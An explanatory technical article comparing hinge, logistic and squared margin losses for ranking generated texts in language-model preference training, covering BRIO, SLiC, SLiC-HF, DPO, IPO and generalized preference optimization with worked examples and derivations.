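# Hinge, logistic and squared margin losses for ranking generated sequences

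## What does it mean to rank generated texts with a margin loss?

A language model gives a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Most of its training raises the probability of texts that people have written. A later stage often compares two texts for the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjusts the model until the better text scores higher, usually by a set amount. A margin loss is the formula that turns each comparison into a penalty, and training changes the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

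Several such formulas are in use. *BRIO* (Liu et al., 2022) and *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao et al., 2022), which introduced SLiC, used a hinge loss. This loss falls in a straight line as the margin grows, then stays at zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), known as DPO, used a logistic loss, which falls along a smooth curve and never stops falling. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) proposed a squared loss called IPO.

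### How a model scores a text, and what ordinary training leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Since a product of several hundred such numbers is minute, researchers work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

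log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

The sequence log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of a text's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a product of 0.01 and a sequence log-probability of about −4.6. Scores nearer zero mean more probable texts. Adding a token can't raise the sum, so longer texts tend to score lower. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the text's length raised to a power α. With α = 0 the sum is unchanged, and with α = 1 it becomes an average per token. However, Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that models generate text from their uncorrected probabilities, and that there is no clear way to sample from the length-corrected ones.

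Ordinary maximum-likelihood training maximises the sequence log-probability of a reference text, such as the summary a newspaper printed with an article. If it succeeded perfectly, the reference would have probability one and every other text zero, whether that text had a single clumsy phrase or was nonsense. The objective has no term that compares two imperfect texts. Real models never reach that point, and they do generalise, so a decent summary often gets a higher probability than a terrible one, but only as a by-product of training. Zhao and colleagues observe that many reference texts per prompt would teach a model the relative frequencies of good answers, but most datasets supply only one.

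Liu and colleagues tested whether BART, a pretrained summarisation model, assigns higher probability to better summaries. They had it write several candidate summaries of each news article, then picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the reference. The gap was wide, with the best candidates averaging 54 on the single-word version of ROUGE and the worst 33. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in general-purpose language models on most of the common preference datasets. Further maximum-likelihood training on the preferred answers alone did not help much, as one would expect, since it does not use the answers people rejected.

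### Preference pairs, gaps and margins

The preference pair supplies the missing information. It consists of two texts for the same prompt, with a label that marks one as the winner and the other as the loser. The label may come from a person or from an automatic score such as ROUGE. When it comes from a person, it is partly random. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability, η here, as the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers the first text of the pair. If η is 0.8, one judge in five would prefer the second. Datasets rarely show this disagreement because, as Chen and colleagues note, most record only a single rater's verdict or an aggregate.

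The gap is the winner's score minus the loser's score under the current model, so it changes with every training step. The margin is the gap at which the loss stops training the model to separate the scores further, and the researcher fixes it in advance. If the winner scores −42 and the loser −45, the gap is 3, and the model already ranks the pair correctly. With a margin of 10, the hinge loss still trains the model to increase the gap, because the gap is 7 below the margin. Researchers use these terms carelessly. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "reward margin" for what we call the gap here.

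The score itself comes in two kinds. In BRIO and SLiC it is the sequence log-probability, with or without the length correction. DPO and IPO compare the trained model with a reference policy, a frozen model that usually serves as the starting point of training. A text's score is then the log of its trained probability over its reference probability, and the gap between two such scores is the log-ratio gap, ρ:

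ρ = log [P(winner) / P_ref(winner)] − log [P(loser) / P_ref(loser)]

A positive ρ means only that the winner gained on the loser relative to the reference policy. The winner can still be less likely than the loser, and its own probability may have fallen. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −50 and the loser −40, and training moves them to −48 and −42. Each moved by 2 in the desired direction, so ρ = 4, but the loser is still 6 units ahead, which makes it about 400 times as likely as the winner. ρ would also be 4 if the winner had fallen to −52 and the loser to −46. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes both points in general form.

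Chen and colleagues distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive ρ, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. Two models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, each had a ranking accuracy of only 42 per cent on one validation set. After length correction, the figures were 54 and 53 per cent respectively.

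### From counting mistakes to convex curves

The obvious way to put pairs in the right order is to minimise the number in the wrong order. This count is the 0-1 loss, to which each pair adds 1 if its gap is zero or negative and 0 if it is positive.

Gradient descent, the method by which nearly all language models learn, cannot minimise a count of misranked pairs. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. But when a gap improves from −6 to −5.9, the count stays the same, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that stochastic gradient descent "fails entirely" on this loss, and that minimising it is NP-hard even for linear rules, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*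 (2025) has the same problem with language models. Its theorem concerns the exact step-shaped loss, but its practical version uses a smoother one.

The usual remedy is to replace the 0-1 loss with a convex surrogate. A curve is convex when the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, so descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. If the surrogate also lies on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere, the training error can never exceed the average surrogate loss, as *Supervised Classification* (2017) explains. For example, if the average hinge loss over 1,000 pairs is 0.2, the total loss is 200. Each misordered pair adds at least 1 to that total, so at most 200 pairs are in the wrong order.

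Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), brought this old theory of classification to preference training. They write each loss as a function of βρ, the scaled gap, where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − βρ)
- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−βρ))
- squared loss: (βρ − 1)²

| Scaled gap βρ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
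| 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge loss | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic loss | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Squared loss | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

When the trained model starts as a copy of the reference policy, every pair begins in the column for 0. All three curves slope downwards there, as Tang and colleagues require of any usable curve, so that training pushes a pair the model has not yet moved in the right direction. At 1 the hinge and squared losses both reach zero, while the logistic loss keeps nearly half its starting value. The losses differ widely at 3. The hinge loss stays at zero and the logistic loss is still falling slightly, but the squared loss rises to 4. It has the same value for a pair in the wrong order at −1, because both lie 2 away from its target.

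The guarantee about misordered pairs is therefore more useful for some losses than for others. For the logistic loss, it holds only after dividing the loss by log 2 (about 0.693), which raises the curve to 1 at a gap of zero. Tang and colleagues plot it this way. For the squared loss, the guarantee holds but is sometimes uninformative, since a model that gives every pair a scaled gap of 3 makes no mistakes and still has an average loss of 4.

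A second kind of guarantee compares a model with the best achievable one. For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues apply a standard result that the shortfall in reward accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An average loss within 0.02 of the minimum therefore guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best possible, while guaranteeing accuracy within 2 points requires an excess loss of at most 0.0002. The theory justifies using the loss as a stand-in for accuracy, but the bound is weak at the loss values that a real training run might reach.

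The losses are convex in the gap, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the gap is a complicated function of those weights. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes for the squared loss, the overall objective is no longer convex once the model is nonlinear.

### One scale for the different notations

The same symbols mean different things in different papers, and the conversions take only a line of algebra. Pulling β out of the hinge loss gives

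max(0, 1 − βρ) = β · max(0, 1/β − ρ)

so the margin, in units of ρ, is δ = 1/β. A larger β means a smaller demand. With β = 0.1 the margin is 10: the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000 over its value under the reference policy. That sounds extreme, but texts are long. If a winner of 200 tokens supplied the whole change, each token's probability would need to rise by about 5 per cent.

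The squared loss works the same way:

(βρ − 1)² = β² · (ρ − 1/β)²

Its target is again 1/β. Azar and colleagues write the IPO target as 1/(2τ), where τ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference policy, so β = 2τ. The leading factors β and β² do not change the target. They scale the penalty, much as a different learning rate would, and matter most when the loss is combined with a second one, because they change the relative weight of the two.

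*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes IPO with β in place of Azar and colleagues' τ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, calls the same constant β_reg and multiplies ρ by it, leaving 1/2 as the target for the product. The β in SLiC is the easiest to misread because it is the margin itself, so a larger β there requires a wider gap between the two sequences' scores.

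| Source | Loss as written there | Margin or target δ | β on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1/β | β |
| Zhao and colleagues, rank loss | max(0, β − gap), without a reference policy | β | 1/β |
| Azar and colleagues, IPO | squared, with target 1/(2τ) | 1/(2τ) | 2τ |
| *Margin Adaptive DPO*, IPO | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) | 2β |
| Winata and colleagues, IPO | (β_reg·ρ − 1/2)² | 1/(2β_reg) | 2β_reg |

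The logistic loss has no δ because its gradient never reaches zero, however large the margin; β only stretches or compresses the curve. Azar and colleagues also use τ for this factor when they write out DPO. At τ = 0.1, their logistic loss has β = 0.1 on the common scale and their squared loss has β = 0.2, so the two losses have different β when compared at equal τ.

### The loss curve was not the only thing that changed

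Rafailov and colleagues derived the logistic curve from two older ideas rather than picking it from a list of surrogates.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, assigns each text a single number, its reward. If two texts have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. This probability is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, 73 per cent when the first is higher by 1, and 95 per cent when it is higher by 3.

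KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of log [P(text) / P_ref(text)] over texts that the trained model generates, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because the average is taken over the model's own output, a fixed set of preference pairs does not determine it.

Between BRIO in 2022 and DPO in 2023, the loss changed from a hinge to a logistic curve derived from the Bradley–Terry model, but so did much else. The score changed from a length-corrected log-probability to a log-ratio against a reference policy. DPO dropped BRIO's anchor term, an extra cross-entropy loss on reference texts that preserved the model's ability to write. The training data changed from a model's own summaries, ranked by ROUGE, to pairs that people had judged, and the tasks expanded from summarisation to include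 dialogue. Any of these changes could account for a difference between the resulting models, so it is unclear whether the Bradley–Terry derivation changed what the models do or only selected one convex curve from a family in which others would have worked as well.

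## How do BRIO and SLiC choose the hinge margin?

A hinge loss needs a margin, the gap that two texts' scores must reach, and the texts don't determine its size. BRIO ranks the texts by quality and sets a larger margin for pairs that are further apart in the ranking. SLiC tested this rule too, but got its best results with one constant margin for every pair.

### BRIO's margin grows with distance in the ranking

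Liu and colleagues start from summarisation models that have finished ordinary training. They use BART for CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with bullet-point highlights, and PEGASUS for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each training article, the model generates 16 candidate summaries by diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds a text token by token and keeps only the few most probable beginnings, which are often near-copies of one another. Diverse beam search splits these beginnings into groups and penalises a group for repeating the choices of the others, so the candidates differ more. Liu and colleagues then rank the candidates by their ROUGE scores against the reference summary, from 1 (best) to 16 (worst).

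A candidate's score, f(S), is its length-corrected log-probability, with exponent α. The loss adds up a hinge term for every pair in the list, where i is the better candidate's rank and j the worse one's:

L_ctr = Σ max(0, (j − i)λ − [f(S_i) − f(S_j)]), over all i < j

The term in square brackets is the gap, and (j − i)λ is the margin. The margin is λ for neighbours in the ranking and 15λ for the best and worst of 16 candidates.

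The rule predates BRIO. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching* for a model that assembles summaries from sentences of the article. They justified it only by the intuition that a pair with a larger difference in rank should have a larger margin. Their scores were cosine similarities between a vector for the summary and a vector for the article. Any λ from 0.005 to 0.05 gave them about the same results, and values outside that range gave worse ones. In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) used the same rule for a separate network that chooses among summaries written by BART, and fixed λ at 0.01 because its value made little difference.

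Cosine similarities always lie between −1 and 1, so a λ of 0.01 means much the same thing on any dataset, but log-probabilities have no such limits. Liu and colleagues searched for λ between 0.00001 and 1, and settled on 0.001 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 for XSum. The smaller λ is stricter in the examples below because α also differs (2.0 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSum). For two texts of the same length L, a gap of λ in the corrected score is a gap of λLᵅ in plain sequence log-probability. That is 0.001 × 60² = 3.6 for 60-token summaries on CNN/DailyMail, and about 0.7 for 25-token summaries on XSum. To meet the margin at these lengths, a summary must be about 37 times as likely as the one ranked just below it on CNN/DailyMail, but only about twice as likely on XSum.

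### A worked list of four summaries

For example, four candidates, listed from best to worst, might have scores of −0.50, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.60, with λ = 0.05. The scores are in the right order, but some of the gaps between them are too small.

| Pair | Gap | Rank-scaled margin | Shortfall | Shortfall with a constant margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
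| 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total loss | | | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A hinge has the same slope however large the shortfall. Each pair that falls short therefore pushes its better text up by one unit and its worse text down by one. Adding up the pushes for each text gives:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
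|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net push, rank-scaled margin | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Net push, constant margin | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Rank scaling spreads the scores by moving the top and bottom texts apart. The constant margin instead pushes apart each of the two close pairs separately, which moves texts 2 and 3 towards each other even though text 2 is better. Once their gap has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.05, the loss on that pair starts to push them apart.

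If each score could move independently, in proportion to its gradient, the constant margin would bring the scores to −0.475, −0.525, −0.575 and −0.625, where the loss is zero. Rank scaling would bring them to almost the same values (−0.474, −0.524, −0.576 and −0.626) in fewer than half as many steps. Most of the extra speed comes from more pairs contributing to the gradient, and a higher learning rate could also provide it. In a real model, the scores can't move independently because they all depend on the same weights.

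Training ends in nearly the same place with either margin because, over a full list, both losses are zero exactly when every neighbouring gap is at least λ. The gap between any two texts is the sum of the neighbouring gaps between them, so if each of those is at least λ, texts i and j are at least (j − i)λ apart. That satisfies the rank-scaled margin, and also the constant one, since (j − i)λ is never less than λ. If some neighbouring gap is below λ, both losses are positive, because both require a gap of λ between neighbours. Rank scaling therefore changes the path of training but not the condition for zero loss.

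The choice of margin still matters when the model doesn't satisfy every pair. Under rank scaling, a tie between the best and worst of 16 candidates adds 15λ to the loss, and a tie between two neighbours in the ranking adds λ. With a constant margin, either tie adds λ. Rank scaling therefore puts more weight on separating good summaries from bad ones than on ordering near-equals.

BRIO's code can give pairs far apart in rank even more weight than the formula does. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), whose summarisation method *BRIDO* builds on BRIO, give a version of the loss adapted from that code. It averages the pairs at each distance in rank and then adds up the averages. Among 16 candidates, the single pair of best and worst therefore counts as much as all 15 neighbouring pairs together. In the list of four, the loss becomes 0.09 and the pushes become about +1.83, +0.17, −0.17 and −1.83. The condition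 for zero loss doesn't change.

### Why BRIO also needs cross-entropy

BART gives the best candidate a higher probability than the worst for 54.80 per cent of articles, and after BRIO training this rises to 79.63 per cent. Liu and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE over all 16 candidates, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a random one. On each model's own candidates, it rose from 0.05 for BART to 0.18 for BRIO. BRIO's ordering is clearly better but still far from correct, so on new articles the model is far from the point where the two kinds of margin agree.

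The summaries also improved. ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the score, rose from 44.29 to 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.46 to 49.07 on XSum. Widening the beam search from 4 to 100 beams, so that it looks through more candidates for a probable text, lowered BART's ROUGE-1 to 42.79 but raised BRIO's to 48.23. A wider search helps only if the probable texts are good, so this is indirect evidence that the training improved the ranking. Ordering the training candidates by BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, instead of ROUGE gave almost the same ROUGE-1 (47.53).

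These results come from a combination of two losses:

L = L_xent + γ · L_ctr

L_xent is the anchor term, cross-entropy on the reference summary. The weight γ sets the strength of the ranking loss, which Liu and colleagues call contrastive. On CNN/DailyMail they tried a wide range of values:

| γ | 0 (BART) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 45.08 | 46.01 | 47.22 | 47.78 | 46.83 |

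The length correction shrinks the ranking loss's gradient, so the anchor counts for more than a ranking weight of 100 suggests. The correction divides the gradient by 3,600 for a 60-token summary with α = 2, but only by about 7 for a 25-token summary with α = 0.6. Liu and colleagues used γ = 100 on both datasets, so the ranking loss has far more influence on XSum.

Trained with the ranking loss alone, the model could no longer write summaries, but it could still choose among BART's. Its choices averaged 47.28 on ROUGE-1, compared with 46.67 for those of Liu and Liu's separate network, which they trained with a very similar loss.

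The failure to generate is unsurprising because the formula contains only differences between the scores of whole texts. If all 16 scores fall by the same amount, the loss does not change, so the model can shift probability to texts outside the ranked set. The loss also doesn't depend on which tokens change the score. A model can lower a bad summary's score by making a single token in it very improbable, but generation relies on sensible probabilities at every step. Liu and colleagues stress this token-level problem and describe cross-entropy as a way to keep the probability balanced across the whole sequence.

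A year earlier, *Alleviating Exposure Bias via Contrastive Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Sun and Li, 2021) had added a likelihood loss for a different reason. Its hinge loss trains the model to score the reference summary above the model's own summary by a constant margin. Once a pair meets the margin, its hinge loss is zero. The likelihood loss lets the model keep learning from that example, which guards against underfitting.

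### SLiC compared four losses

Zhao and colleagues also trained PEGASUS models on candidates the models had generated themselves, with 15 per prompt from ordinary beam search. They ordered the candidates by similarity to the reference, which they measured from the model's internal vectors over spans of one to eight tokens. This avoids training on ROUGE and then reporting ROUGE. Under otherwise equal settings, ordering by internal vectors improved on the starting model by 3.20 per cent, almost as much as the 3.26 per cent from ordering by ROUGE.

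They then compared four losses. In their formulas, the gap is a difference in plain sequence log-probability, s is a candidate's similarity to the reference, and β is SLiC's parameter for the size of the margin.

- Rank loss, with a constant margin: max(0, β − gap)
- Margin loss, with a margin scaled by similarity: max(0, β(s_winner − s_loser) − gap)
- List-wise rank loss, taken from BRIO: the sum over all pairs of max(0, β(j − i) − gap)
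- Expected reward loss, with no margin: −Σ s_i p_i, where p_i is a candidate's share of the probability that the model gives to the whole list

The names are easy to mix up, since the "rank loss" is the one that ignores how far apart two texts are in rank. The rank loss and the margin loss use pairs drawn at random from the candidates, while the list-wise and reward losses use the list as a whole. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each loss separately, and β wherever the loss has one. They measured the gain over the starting model in a combined ROUGE score, averaged over four summarisation datasets:

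| Loss | Relative gain |
|---|---|
| Constant margin | 4.27% |
| Margin scaled by similarity | 3.63% |
| Margin scaled by rank (BRIO's list-wise loss) | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 3.47% |

SLiC tested rank scaling and did best without it, but the advantage was small. The gain was 4.27 per cent without rank scaling and 3.49 per cent with it, a difference of about a quarter of a ROUGE point. BRIO's list-wise loss scored very slightly higher on CNN/DailyMail and on RedditTIFU, a set of informal stories from Reddit. It was about 0.3 points behind on XSum and 0.8 behind on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues with only 818 validation examples. SAMSum alone accounts for about four-fifths of the overall difference. Tuning also matters at this scale, because the constant margin gained only 4.06 per cent when Zhao and colleagues ran it with fixed settings for another comparison.

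The comparison with BRIO's loss also changed two things at once, the margin and the switch from sampled pairs to full lists. The comparison between the constant margin and the similarity-scaled one isolates the effect of the margin better, because both used sampled pairs. These two margins require different score gaps for the loss to reach zero. Similarity differences add up along the list just as rank differences do, but they are uneven, so two candidates of nearly equal quality may keep nearly equal scores. The constant margin requires the same minimum gap between those two as between a good summary and a terrible one, yet it gave the better result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact values of their similarity.

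Lee, Goka and Ko, however, tried scaling the margin by rank and by the difference in quality score, and their best model on both datasets used the difference in score. This is only some evidence for that choice, because their hyperparameter search also varied several other settings and did not include a constant margin. Their main change was to rank each candidate by its similarity to the other candidates instead of to the reference summary. Reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail and XSum often contain facts that are missing from the article, so a model that learns to resemble them can learn to invent facts. They reasoned that an invented detail seldom appears in many candidates. GPT-4 rated the factual consistency of their summaries at 3.91 on XSum, compared with 3.68 for BRIO, and at 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 4.45.

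Others have kept BRIO's loss but ranked candidates with a measure suited to their task instead of ROUGE. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, translate English sentences into formal logic and score each translation by how many successful proofs an automatic theorem prover can build with it. They keep the rank-scaled margin and the cross-entropy term. *SCURank* (2026) ranks summaries by the richness and importance of the facts in them and uses BRIO's framework to train a model on that ranking.

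### The anchor in SLiC

SLiC's results without an anchor are hard to reconcile with BRIO's. Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 4.06 per cent with cross-entropy on the reference text as the anchor, 4.09 per cent with a KL term, and 3.48 per cent with no anchor, which is about 85 per cent of the full effect. The models trained without an anchor could still write their own summaries, whereas BRIO's model could not after training on the ranking loss alone. The two set-ups differ in the score, the candidates, the margin and the training schedule, and no experiment in either work isolates the cause. An anchor is therefore a sensible precaution for a hinge loss on sequence log-probabilities, but models don't always need one to keep their ability to write.

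The KL term compares the model's token probabilities on the reference text with those of a frozen copy from before the ranking stage. This copy is similar to the reference policy that DPO later used, but SLiC uses it only in the KL term, not in the scores that the hinge compares.

For their final models, Zhao and colleagues chose the constant margin with the KL anchor and set β to 10. Because the score has no length correction or reference policy, the loss reaches zero only when the model makes the better text about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one, however similar the two are. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail, just above BRIO's 47.78. But it was about five times the size of BRIO's BART, so the comparison isn't evidence for either margin.

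### SLiC-HF: a constant margin on human preferences

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the method to human judgements. Their loss keeps the constant margin, now written δ, and the cross-entropy anchor with weight λ:

max(0, δ − gap) − λ log P(reference)

They chose the constant-margin loss for its simplicity and because it fits pairwise feedback naturally. When a person merely picks the better of two summaries, the verdict contains neither a distance in rank nor a similarity score from which to compute a larger or smaller margin. Winata and colleagues describe δ as either a constant or a difference in score or rank, but the *SLiC-HF* experiments used a fixed value of 1.0. The winner then needs to be only about 2.7 times as likely as the loser. (Margins that depend on the strength of a preference came back later, inside logistic losses.)

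The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. The direct version of the method trains on those pairs. In another version, the model generates eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons picks the winners in a knockout tournament among them. The tournament produces seven of the 28 possible pairs. The argument about neighbouring gaps doesn't apply here, because the loss can reach zero while many of the eight summaries remain unordered relative to one another.

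Zhao, Joshi and colleagues measured how often the ranking model preferred a generated summary to the one a person had written:

| Training | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight summaries | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, with the tournament | 86.21% |

Most of the gain over further fine-tuning presumably comes from using the losers as well as the winners. The tournament's figure may be too high, because the same ranking model selected the training pairs and scored the results, but human raters broadly agreed with it. Across 100 posts, they chose the summary from tournament-trained SLiC-HF as the best of four 73 per cent of the time, the human-written one 13 per cent, and those from the two fine-tuned models 5 per cent each. In a separate comparison, they preferred SLiC-HF by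 66 per cent to 34 over a model about eight times larger, trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. SLiC-HF's summaries were a little longer, and among summaries of similar length the two methods did about equally well.

Both versions made the summaries longer. With the tournament, the average length grew to 38 words, from about 24 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the direct version, the summaries kept getting longer even as the loss fell as expected, so Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. They suspect the cause is training on text from other models, which the model being trained would rarely write itself. The tournament version, which trains on the model's own summaries, converged reliably with the same hinge and kind of anchor.

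The choice of anchor text made little difference. With the tournament, cross-entropy on human-written summaries gave a win rate of 86.21 per cent, and cross-entropy on the model's own best summaries gave 85.51 per cent. The method therefore works without human-written summaries as anchors. It also does not require a second copy of the model in memory, as a KL term would.

*SLiC-HF* made fewer changes at once than DPO, which appeared in the same year. It added human preferences but kept the hinge, the plain sequence log-probability and the anchor, so learning directly from human preference pairs did not require a logistic loss or a Bradley–Terry derivation. The experiments did not test whether a logistic loss would have done better on the same pairs.

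## Which parts of DPO come from the Bradley–Terry model?

SLiC-HF trained on human preference pairs, using a hinge loss on plain log-probabilities. DPO uses the same kind of data, but Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train on preferences. The Bradley–Terry model enters only near the end of the derivation, where it helps produce the logistic curve. The reference policy and β come from a separate assumption about how far the trained model should move from its starting point.

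### From a reward to the best policy

RLHF has two stages. A reward model learns from preference pairs to give each text a number, r(text). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write texts with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(text)] − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref)

E is the average over texts that the trained model P generates, and β is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. Without this penalty, the best policy would always generate the text with the highest reward. That would be risky, because the reward model is accurate only on texts similar to its training data.

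This problem has an exact solution:

P*(text) = P_ref(text) · exp(r(text)/β) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of P_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible texts, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. P* maximizes the objective because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(P ‖ P*). Only the second term depends on P, and it is zero when P equals P* and negative otherwise.

For example, suppose that only three texts can follow a prompt:

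| Text | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, text C has the highest reward but is still less likely than B, because the reference policy rarely generates it. Halving β weakens the KL divergence penalty, and C becomes the most likely text.

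### Subtracting two rewards removes Z

The formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(text) = β log [P*(text) / P_ref(text)] + β log Z

In the example, Z is a sum of three terms. For a language model, it is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too expensive to compute. But Z is the same for all texts that follow one prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another:

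r(winner) − r(loser) = βρ

The log-ratio gap ρ therefore comes from the KL penalty and a subtraction. In the table, with β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.23 for B and −0.77 for A. The difference is 1, the same as between their rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be replaced by exactly one of the form β log(P/P_ref) without changing the Bradley–Terry preferences or the best policy. Adding the same number, say 5, to the reward of every text for one prompt changes neither, so rewards that differ only in this way are equivalent. They state the theorem for rewards under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, but the proof's construction starts from an arbitrary reward function.

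Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model either, since many other losses also depend only on the difference between two rewards. Tang and colleagues argue that the difference arises because RLHF maximises a reward, which presupposes that a single number can describe each text. This is still a substantial assumption, because it puts all the texts in one order from worst to best, and people's preferences need not fit such an order.

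### Where the logistic curve comes from

Bradley–Terry now turns the reward difference into a probability. Substituting βρ for the difference gives σ(βρ) as the probability that a judge prefers the winner. Maximum likelihood then selects the policy under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. This means minimising the average of

−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

which is the logistic loss. Bradley–Terry supplies the sigmoid, and maximum likelihood supplies the negative logarithm.

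| Ingredient of the derivation | What it contributes to DPO |
|---|---|
| Reward minus β times KL divergence | The log-ratio to the reference policy, and β |
| Comparison of two texts for one prompt | The cancellation of Z, which leaves βρ |
| Bradley–Terry model | The sigmoid |
| Maximum likelihood | The negative logarithm, which completes the logistic loss |

A different model of how judges choose would replace the sigmoid with a different curve. Bradley–Terry can be derived by assuming that a judge's opinion of each text is its reward plus a random error from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. If the errors were normally distributed instead, the curve would be the cumulative normal, and the rest of the derivation would stay the same.

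Researchers used the logistic loss for ranking before DPO. In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues published RankNet, a neural network that ordered search results and was trained by applying this loss to the difference between two results' scores. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, note that the loss is common in work on ranking, often without mention of Bradley–Terry. It was already the usual loss for the reward model in RLHF. DPO kept that loss and replaced the reward model's scores with the language model's own log-ratios.

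### Other curves fit in the same place

The derivation doesn't depend on the logistic curve until the end, so another curve can replace it. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method called RSO, compared hinge and logistic losses on the same log-ratio gap. Tang and colleagues later generalized the idea in a method called generalized preference optimization (GPO), which takes a loss f that could train a reward model on the difference r(winner) − r(loser) and replaces that difference with βρ.

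Their Theorem 1 compares two ways of using the same f. The first fits a reward function with f and then finds the best policy for it under the KL penalty, and the second minimises f(βρ) directly over policies. The theorem states that the policy that globally minimises the direct loss is also the best policy for a reward function that globally minimises the reward loss. By the identity above, every reward difference equals βρ for the corresponding best policy, so the two losses are the same quantity in different variables. The argument does not require f to be logistic or people's preferences to follow Bradley–Terry.

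Tang and colleagues list six candidate loss functions, three of which had no counterpart in preference training at the time. Each function's slope at zero follows from its formula.

| Loss | f(βρ) | Slope at βρ = 0 | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −0.5 | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −1 | SLiC |
| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | −2 | IPO |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | −1 | None |
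| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − βρ)² | −2 | None |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(βρ))² | −0.25 | None |

The entry for SLiC is only approximate, because GPO applies the hinge to ρ and leaves out the anchor term. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe the whole family as convex. This loss levels off at 1 when the loser is far ahead, so a badly misranked pair has little influence on training.

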